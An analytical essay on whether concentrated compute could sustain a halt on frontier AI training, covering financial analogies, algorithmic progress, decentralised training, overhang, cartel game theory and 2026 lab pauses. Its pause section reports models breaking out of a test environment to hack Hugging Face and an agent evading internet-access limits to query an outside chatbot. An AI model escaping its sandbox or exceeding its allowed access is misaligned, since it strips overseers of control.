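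| Each class in its own clearing house | 4 × √11 = 13.3 | 60% |
| All classes in one clearing house | √44 = 6.6 | 30% |

A single clearing house for everything is therefore much better than four specialised ones, and one specialised clearing house is slightly worse than none. Duffie and Zhu show that separate clearing houses always leave more exposure than a combined one. The benefit also depends on who trades with whom. Rodney Garratt and Peter Zimmerman found that a clearing house is unlikely to help when a network already relies on a few key firms, according to FindKnowDo's *NY Fed Releases Paper Regarding Central Clearing*.

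When everything is cleared in one place, all the remaining exposure is to the clearing house. It protects itself by collecting collateral and making its members share losses, but these defences can fail. In October 1987, Hong Kong's futures exchange closed for four days and needed a rescue because its guarantee fund could not cover the losses. In 2018, one Norwegian electricity trader's default used up about two-thirds of the shared fund at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm. Heath, Kelly and Manning quote the economist Craig Pirrong's warning that clearing rules reduce some risks but "simply relocate others".

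Pooling compute saves resources for the same mathematical reason. If five developers each keep 100,000 chips spare for sudden, independent peaks in demand, a shared reserve of about 224,000 chips (100,000 × √5) would protect them about as well as 500,000 chips held separately. A shared reserve is part of what a cloud provider sells. The saving disappears when everyone's demand peaks together, as seems to have happened in early 2026, when rental prices jumped.

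Failures spread differently in computing than in finance. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted websites, banks and apps around the world for most of a day. But a training run that loses its chips can restart from its last saved copy. A chain of defaults could start only from the contracts between the companies that own and rent the chips.

### Banks too big to fail

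Governments tend to rescue a bank whose failure would bring down others. Lenders who expect a rescue charge such a bank less interest than its risk warrants. Viral Acharya, Deniz Anginer and Joseph Warburton estimated that the largest American financial institutions borrowed about 0.3 percentage points more cheaply for this reason between 1990 and 2012, and over one point more cheaply in 2009. The IMF estimated in 2014 that this implicit subsidy was worth up to $70 billion a year in the United States and up to $300 billion in the euro area. But the US Government Accountability Office found that by 2013, after new rules and calmer markets, this advantage had shrunk or even reversed.

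Some of the evidence that protected banks take more risk comes from Germany, where a 2001 agreement with the European Commission ended the states' guarantees of their savings banks. Reint Gropp, Christian Gruendl and Andre Guettler compared these banks with others that had never had a guarantee. The savings banks reduced their risk once they knew they would lose protection, chiefly by dropping their riskiest borrowers. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of large and small banks, which differ in many other ways.

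In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could help pay for chips. She withdrew the remark within a day, and Altman said the company did not want guarantees for its data centres. A borrowing subsidy on the scale of the banks' would speed up AI only slightly. An interest rate 0.3 percentage points lower on $100 billion of debt would save $300 million a year, enough to buy about 10,000 H100s at 2025 prices.

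Expected rescues could matter more for a halt. Compute providers have borrowed and built in reliance on spending commitments from Anthropic and other developers. If a pause cut off the revenue developers need to meet those commitments, losses would spread from developers to compute providers and then to their lenders. A government could cover those losses with loans, as central banks do for banks, but the more it would have to lend, the less willing it would be to order the pause. This effect comes from concentrated ownership and use of compute, and would be just as strong if dozens of firms made chips.

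### What customer checks catch

Banks have to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Proposals for checks on compute customers follow this model, but its record is poor. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of it, probably about 0.2%. Europol found that EU countries froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and eventually confiscated 1.1%. Ronald Pol, a researcher on money laundering, estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances worldwide.

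These figures are rough because nobody knows how much criminal money exists. They also include only money that the authorities took. Checks may deter some crime or make laundering more expensive, and bank records help convict people whose money is already gone. But a system that misses 98% of its target would be useless for enforcing a ban on training runs.

Compute providers should do much better, because they have far less to search. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2023, and officials could closely examine only a small share of them. Very few customers rent 10,000 AI chips or more, so a provider can know each one individually, and none can pass for an ordinary household. Splitting a training run across thousands of small accounts also slows it down, because the chips have to exchange messages, whereas a money launderer can split a large sum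 into thousands of small payments and lose little of it.

Compute providers' advantage over banks shrinks as the limit on training compute gets lower. Under the MIRI treaty, a few hundred H100s would be enough for a banned run, and many ordinary businesses rent that many. Providers would then have to pick out a few suspicious customers from many innocent ones, as banks do.

Banks also show the risk of relying on a company to pay for checks on customers it profits from. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. It had left $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored over six years while it held down its compliance budget, and criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. A compute provider would face a stronger temptation to neglect its checks, because a single frontier developer can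 account for a large share of its revenue. Its reports to a regulator would reveal this neglect only if someone outside the company checked them against what the chips were doing.

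## How long would a halt based on chokepoints last?

A halt on frontier training might hold for one to four years before a group with 1% of the leaders' compute could match the models that existed when the halt began. The range is wide because nobody has good measurements of how fast training methods improve, and a halt might slow that improvement. Training over the internet could shorten the time further, though it is still far from frontier scale. If factories keep making chips during the halt, developers will also restart with several times the capacity they had when they stopped.

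### How fast training methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing models that reached the same test scores at different dates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if methods improved threefold a year, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. Better training data counts as algorithmic progress too, and may account for much of it.

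Epoch AI's best-known estimate, from 2024, is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. It covers only models up to 2023 and only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's 2025 paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a factor of about six with its main method and ten with a simpler method that it describes as unreliable.

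Aaron Scher of MIRI found much faster progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He measured catch-up, which is how quickly later developers can repeat a capability with less compute. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the output of stronger models. For a dozen score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each level between 2023 and 2025. That minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median level and 57-fold a year in an average weighted by his own judgement of the data.

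| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher, median and weighted average | 16× and 57× | 2–30,000× for single score levels |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20× | 2–200× |

A critic told Scher that a method whose results ran from twofold to 30,000-fold could not be reliable. Scher replied that he did not trust the exact number either, which is why he gave such a wide interval for his overall judgement. But the critic's own forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13-fold, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the answer. Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, which came seven and a half months later, beat the older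 with a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a fall of about 40-fold a year.

A high rate supports MIRI's case for acting soon, but one of the researchers behind Epoch AI's lower figures has also raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He considers the evidence poor, partly because companies rarely disclose their training compute and the statistical models assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Correcting that assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

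Prices suggest a lower rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a study of the cost of running models of a given quality. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the study attributes a threefold yearly improvement to better methods. This is only a rough check, because the study measured the cost of using models rather than training them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

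### When a small group catches up

Suppose a halt freezes the largest training run at its current size, and a group outside the halt can gather a fraction *f* of that compute. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor *g* each year, the group can match the old frontier after

*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln *g* years.

With 1% of frontier compute, this takes 4.2 years at *g* = 3, 2.6 years at *g* = 6 and 1.7 years at *g* = 16. The table repeats the calculation for groups of different sizes, assuming that the halt froze the frontier at 10²⁶ FLOP and that each group runs its H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation.

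| Group's chips | Share of a 10²⁶ FLOP run | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 H100s | 10% | 2.1 years | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 290 H100s | 1% | 4.2 years | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 16 H100s | 0.055% | 6.8 years | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| One H100 | 0.0035% | 9.4 years | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

The row for 290 H100s corresponds to the MIRI treaty's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the row for 16 H100s corresponds to the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored. To keep the same capability out of reach, states would have to divide the limit by *g* every year. After three years at *g* = 16, the treaty's limit would be about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in a week. Barnett expects controlling compute to become infeasible around when a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model.

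Cheaper hardware shortens these times a little. With the 30% yearly gain in computing per dollar, a group with a fixed budget closes the gap with the frontier by a factor of 1.3*g* a year. At *g* = 3, a group starting with 1% of frontier compute catches up in 3.4 years instead of 4.2.

Catching up to the old frontier is dangerous only if models at that level were already dangerous. If a dangerous model would take ten times as much compute as the largest run before the halt, the group has to make up a factor of 1,000 instead of 100, which would take 6.3 years at *g* = 3 or 2.5 years at *g* = 16. Progress would probably also slow once the group passed the old frontier, because it would have no stronger model to copy. A halt that starts well before the danger point therefore lasts longer, but as Barnett says, nobody knows where that point is.

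### Whether methods would keep improving

The formula assumes that research carries on as before. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a halt that also limited experiments could lower *g*.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute went into the experiments in the papers that introduced 36 pre-training innovations adopted by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or little more than a day on one H100. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic. Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s.

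That finding gives every innovation equal weight and covers only published experiments. Failed attempts and later tests at larger scale would add to the total. But researchers who were short of compute would probably have used it more carefully.

A cap may also affect future research more than it would have affected past research. The compute used for innovations that needed substantial training has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues to 2028, the median such innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the median cluster will have about 1,000 H100s. The MIRI treaty's limits would then block a good deal of this work.

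Progress might also slow because much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may have come from using a few old ones at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to transformers, which save more compute in larger runs. For very small models, a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, compared with the 22,000 that Epoch AI's trend implies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gains would have been far smaller if developers had not kept increasing their compute. If so, freezing the scale would stop that source of progress, and a small group would have to wait for someone to discover another improvement as large as the transformer.

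This evidence comes from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times as large. It also leaves out most of the gains from better data, which might continue under a halt. In one early case, a model distilled from a larger one kept 97% of the larger model's performance using 3% of its training compute. A halt would leave the existing frontier models in use, so others could keep distilling them.

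A halt on large training runs alone would probably slow algorithmic progress only modestly, because developers could still do most of their experiments. Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some research to sustain a halt for more than a few months. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a published method, whereas states could repair a failure in chip monitoring.

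### Do small models end up almost as good?

A small group might not need to match the frontier if coming close were enough. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with fixed budgets will approach the performance of the largest ones even without a halt. They start from a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier models that predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, from the training compute *C* in FLOP:

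loss = 1,070 × *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7.

No amount of compute can bring the error, or loss, below 1.7, and the part above 1.7 shrinks ever more slowly as compute grows. The predicted loss is 1.90 for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and 1.80 for one of 10²⁶ FLOP, so 100 times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 5%.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 per model with a leader that starts from the same budget and spends 3.57 times as much each year. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold. The gap in loss between their models grows at first because extra compute still lowers the leader's loss a lot. It peaks at 0.20 after about 3.3 years, falls to 0.09 after ten years and nearly disappears after twenty. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly with compute, the gap peaks after about nine years.

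A small difference in loss can still matter a great deal in practice. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and another 90%. If the task has 20 steps and all must be right, the first model succeeds 36% of the time and the second 12%. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a model in which leaders keep their advantage for longer on tasks with more steps.

Gundlach and colleagues' real-world evidence is mixed. Among models that anyone can pay to use, those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (pieces of text) have come much closer to the best on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This shows how cheaply people can run good models, but large developers made many of them. When the researchers compared models by size, as a stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to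 reinforcement learning, where a model can learn skills that are not in any human text, or to contests between models, where a slight advantage might decide the outcome.

For a halt, the frontier may matter more than the average gap. If the danger begins at a certain level of capability, a model just above that level is dangerous even if its loss is almost the same as that of a safe model just below it. Convergence would then be reassuring only while the frontier stayed below that level. If the frontier had already passed it when the halt began, convergence would soon bring many small developers past it too.

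### Training across distant sites

A group could also raise *f* by pooling chips in different places, but home internet connections are far too slow for the data exchange that chips make after every training step. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one exchange for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

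The main remedy is for sites to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. This cuts communication by up to 500-fold with only a small loss in quality. Sites can also send rounded numbers, which take less space, and keep training while the messages travel. The compute needed to reach the same result rises with the number of sites. Eight sites need 1.5 times as much as one, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much.

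*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by hyperscalers across several of their own data centres from training by volunteers over the internet. Hyperscalers are much closer to training at frontier scale this way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. But each site would draw about 800 megawatts, 80 times the minimum that satellites can reliably detect, so this kind of training would do little to weaken a halt.

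Training a model over the internet is harder to monitor, but the runs are much smaller. By the end of 2025, the largest had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest frontier models. One of them produced INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model. The largest active network Epoch AI found was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre.

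The scale of these projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. A halt would make the gap easier to close, because the frontier would stop moving. At 20-fold growth, a thousandfold gap would disappear in

ln 1,000 / ln 20 ≈ 2.3 years,

or 1.7 years if methods also improved threefold a year.

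Growth that fast is unlikely to last, since it started from almost nothing and would soon need a very large number of chips. The biggest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak it could have done 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The Bitcoin network is a more worrying comparison, because its members own about $30 billion of equipment, and AI hardware worth that much could do a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP run. But Bitcoin pays its members for their computing, and an AI network would first have to find a way to reward its own members. Epoch AI thinks training over the internet is technically feasible at frontier scale but doubts that anyone will gather enough compute for it this decade.

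Newer methods have not yet changed this. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) divides a model into blocks that different computers can train separately, so no computer has to hold the whole model. On a small text model, this worked nearly as well as ordinary training. However, the largest shared training run used a single machine with eight chips, and in simulations quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived on time. Toth and Oprisa both work for the company developing the method, which has not yet tested it near frontier scale.

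### What builds up during a pause

A compute overhang is unused capacity that accumulates during a pause and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. If the world's stock of AI chips kept tripling each year, as Epoch AI expected it to in 2026, a one-year pause on training that began with 20 million H100e would end with 60 million, and a two-year pause would end with 180 million.

Companies would still have a use for the chips, because they could run existing models on them. But deliveries might grow more slowly if investors expected companies to have no better models to sell. Even if deliveries stayed at their 2025 level of about 13 million H100e a year, the stock would grow by two-thirds during a one-year pause.

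The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. The table is based on three assumptions: the stock of chips triples each year unless production stops, methods improve threefold each year unless research stops, and frontier developers' effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year. The third column gives the build-up in months of normal progress, and the last gives the delay that remains from the one-year pause if developers can use the whole build-up at once.

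| What stops for a year | Effective compute at the end | Progress released at once | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 9× | 11 months | 1 month |
| Large training runs and chip production | 3× | 5 months | 7 months |
| Large training runs and research on methods | 3× | 5 months | 7 months |
| All three | 1× | None | 12 months |

On these assumptions, a pause on training alone gains very little time after it ends, although safety researchers would still have had the year of the pause to work. Also stopping chip production preserves about half of the delay that would otherwise be lost. It makes the best use of concentration too, and Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips that companies have already sold. The MIRI treaty would let production continue and send the new chips to monitored data centres, so the overhang would keep growing and the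 halt would depend entirely on the monitoring.

Production could not restart instantly either, so after a freeze the stock would grow from its old level rather than jump to where it would have been without the freeze.

### Is the overhang a reason not to pause?

*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause could end in a "fast takeoff", in which one or a few AI systems suddenly become much more capable and gain immense power. During the pause, safety researchers could test their ideas only on older models. If society copes better with gradual change, a jump of 11 months' progress could be more dangerous than the same progress spread over a year.

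*Against “argument from overhang risk”* objects that people often confuse the claim that a pause does harm with the weaker claim that it helps less than it seems to. The table supports only the weaker claim. The stronger one also requires evidence that the sudden jump adds more danger than the extra year of preparation removes, and nobody has measured either effect.

The size of the jump is also in dispute. In a discussion of the same essay, one reader supposed that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing after a three-year pause, because each of three new generations of chips would be four times as good as the last. At the measured improvement rate of 1.3-fold a year, the same money would buy only 2.2 times as much. Most of an overhang would therefore come from the number of chips delivered during the pause rather than from better chips, and a freeze on production could prevent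 those deliveries.

There is little historical evidence for a sudden jump in progress after a pause. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for technologies that stalled and then leapt back to their earlier trend. It found only partial cases, such as land speed records, where the burst of progress did not last. A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that most technologies are held back by research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which would keep getting cheaper. This distinction is fair, and it makes the historical record weaker evidence about AI.

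Developers would also need time to use the extra capacity, since they would still test methods at intermediate sizes first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes investors' caution about very large expansions, which could slow developers further. After a one-year pause, though, much of the money would already be spent and the data centres built. Testing and investor caution would slow a tenfold or hundredfold increase more than a threefold one.

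Much also depends on how the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists several ways a limit on training compute could end suddenly, such as expiring on a fixed date or a government changing its mind. States could instead raise the limit in steps. If they tripled it every six months, a ninefold build-up in compute would take at least six months to reach the largest training runs, leaving time to test the new models between the two steps. This would work only if monitoring continued after the pause.

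## Would the companies and governments that control compute agree to stop?

In September 2026 the heads of four leading American AI developers said publicly, on the same day, that AI should advance more slowly, but none committed to a limit on training. Three training pauses that summer and autumn each involved one company stopping part of its own work after its own safety failures. The American and Chinese governments began talks on AI safety but announced no limit on training either. Having few parties probably made talks easier to start, but it did not remove each party's fear that another would carry on.

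### Why a small group should find it easier

Economists study restraint between rivals with a repeated pricing game. Suppose *n* equal firms sell the same product and set their prices once a year. If all keep the price high, they share a yearly profit of π, so each earns π/*n*. A firm that charges slightly less takes every customer and earns the whole π that year. The others then cut prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit in later years.

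Let δ be the value a firm places today on a dollar it will earn next year. Keeping the price high forever is worth π/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …), or π/(*n*(1 − δ)). Restraint holds if this is at least as much as the cheat earns:

π/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ π, so δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and twenty need 0.95. A firm in a larger group gets a smaller share from restraint but could still take the whole market by cheating, so it has to care more about the future to hold back.

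The result also depends on how soon the others notice cheating. If they take *T* years, the condition becomes δᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. Five firms need a δ of only 0.64 if they can spot cheating within six months, but 0.89 if it takes them two years, so better monitoring can make up for impatience.

Experiments suggest that five frontier developers may be few enough to reach an agreement if they can discuss it, but too many to hold back without talking. Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler found in 2004 that pairs of players sometimes restrained themselves without communicating, while groups of four or more did not. In a 2012 experiment by Miguel Fonseca and Normann, groups of every size tested earned more when players could talk.

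### When cheating could end the game

The pricing game assumes that firms compete again every year, so the others can always punish one that cheats. But a developer that secretly kept training might gain a lead the others could never close, for example by automating its own research, and they would have no later chance to punish it.

Suppose a developer that cheats has a probability *q* of winning the whole market for good and otherwise gets nothing. Winning is worth π/(1 − δ) and restraint is worth 1/*n* of that, so restraint holds only if *q* is at most 1/*n*. That limit is 50% for two developers, 20% for five and 5% for twenty. Having fewer rivals still helps, but patience no longer does, because it raises the value of winning and the value of restraint in the same proportion.

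The danger of a secret run can make it less tempting, as in the race models. If such a run has a 30% chance of winning, but a third of those wins would end in a catastrophe that left the winner with nothing, the chance of a useful win falls to 20%, which is just low enough for five developers to hold back.

Real developers are also unequal. A developer will cheat if its chance of winning exceeds *s*, the share of the profits it expects under restraint. If profits were divided in proportion to the compute that the five American developers had at the end of 2025, *s* would be 28% for OpenAI and 10% for SpaceXAI. The agreement would hold only if its smallest member were willing to stay in it, and a Chinese developer outside it would have no share to lose.

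### Three pauses in 2026

Employees were the first to call for a joint slowdown that year. In July, senior staff from several laboratories signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is the same problem as in the pricing game, where nobody wants to hold back alone. The signatories asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). More than 1,300 laboratory employees signed the statement, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*.

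OpenAI then held back alone, though briefly. On 18 August it said it had paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models "intended for deployment", according to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. OpenAI later wrote that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. One reason for the pause was that in July its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason, early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the company's safety rules.

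A two-week pause is more than half as long as OpenAI's lead in compute over Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, which was less than four weeks. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced with the pause may set the company back further. SmarterX estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. If that applied to all of OpenAI's compute, the delay would be about four weeks, assuming effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

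Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if the safeguards in its risk report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, disclosed that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

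OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, had paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its extra safeguards.

| Pause | Who decided | What stopped | How long |
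|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | No end date announced |

Nothing public suggests that a compute provider or chip supplier had any part in these pauses. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave could in principle have cut off OpenAI's compute after the attack on Hugging Face, and Amazon and Google could have done the same to Anthropic. The pauses therefore show that a developer will sometimes stop itself for a few weeks, but not whether a compute owner would force a customer to stop.

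### A call to slow down, and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the whole industry slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

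Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those countries' governments would seek an agreement with China. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so even full agreement on his plan would not amount to a pause.

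The chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied in support the same day. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supports slowing down, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. His view matters because Microsoft rents chips to OpenAI, but his support for a slowdown doesn't mean Microsoft would cut OpenAI off.

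Support came quickly because so few people had to give it, but it committed them to little, since nobody had proposed a numerical limit on training. Without one, developers cannot tell whether a rival has broken its word, so they never begin the punishment that supports restraint in the pricing game.

Even the commitment on evaluators proved hard to keep in full. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets. The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. An evaluator paid that much might hesitate to report that its client had broken a pledge.

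In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei turned his plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own development, and a managed pace at the frontier. He again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that developers can build AI safely.

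Only the first of those grounds depends on what others do. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, better verification could bring him to agree to stop, but otherwise no amount of compute concentration or monitoring would.

### The White House's answer

The US government had already turned down a pause. In early September the Treasury's position was that America can't stop "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. After Amodei's first essay, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

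On 29 September he nevertheless signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Nvidia signed, as did Meta, which had not joined the earlier calls. But an auditor or a board committee does not limit how much a company trains or how many chips Nvidia sells, so the accord's commitments are much weaker than a pause would need.

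### The antitrust suit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the four companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, mainly through the public statements of 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani reports that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and Fortune reports that they accept companies' right to ask Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption.

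American antitrust law punishes agreements between competitors, but similar behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. The plaintiffs must therefore show that Altman, Musk and Hassabis joined a plan rather than merely shared an opinion. If they succeed, a safety motive may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and held that Congress, not the society, had to decide whether competition was too dangerous.

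The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to have the claims against it split off and sent to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported 16 November), but that ruling did not decide whether the companies had an agreement.

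Even if the suit fails, it may keep companies from discussing training limits, because their lawyers now have a strong reason to prevent those conversations. The experiments suggest that a group of five needs to talk. Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before strengthening confidence in its safety. Both can be right, because a company can admit evaluators on its own but can't agree with its rivals on the size of their next training runs without legal risk.

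The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, might provide the waiver. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Nobody has tried it for an agreement to produce less of something, and it would need the support of a president who has dismissed the idea.

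### Debt, share sales and shared chips

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public while they discussed slowing down. Anthropic's offering could value the company at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has told investors its potential market is $30 trillion. Few investors would expect it to reach much of that market with the models it had in 2026.

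Anthropic's spending commitments also depend on growth. They total about $895 billion, or thirty years of revenue at the rate the company had reached in spring 2026. Revenue has been growing fast and the payments are spread over many years, so the commitments are not a sign of insolvency. But they would make it hard for Anthropic to accept a long halt.

A short pause is easier to afford. A developer that stops training can use the freed chips to serve customers, and Anthropic was already short of capacity for this. If developers paused together, they also wouldn't risk losing those customers to a better model. A joint pause of some months might therefore cost the leaders little or even raise their profits. The financial obstacle grows with the length of the pause, as investors lower their earnings expectations.

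A company that rents chips to a rival has a financial reason to oppose a halt, but it could also help enforce one. SpaceX receives $15 billion a year from Anthropic, and a halt that reduced Anthropic's need for chips would threaten that income. Like any compute provider, SpaceX could also help detect a breach and cut its customer off. Cutting Anthropic off to enforce a private agreement, however, would risk a second antitrust claim, because competitors who jointly deny a firm its supplies are taking part in a group boycott. Rented chips would therefore be much more useful for enforcing a government's limit than a private one.

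### Would a freeze protect the leaders?

Smaller developers suspect the leaders would benefit from stopping. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market. He puts his institute about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a "privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most compute. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that rivals that are shut out end up selling to a leader or closing.

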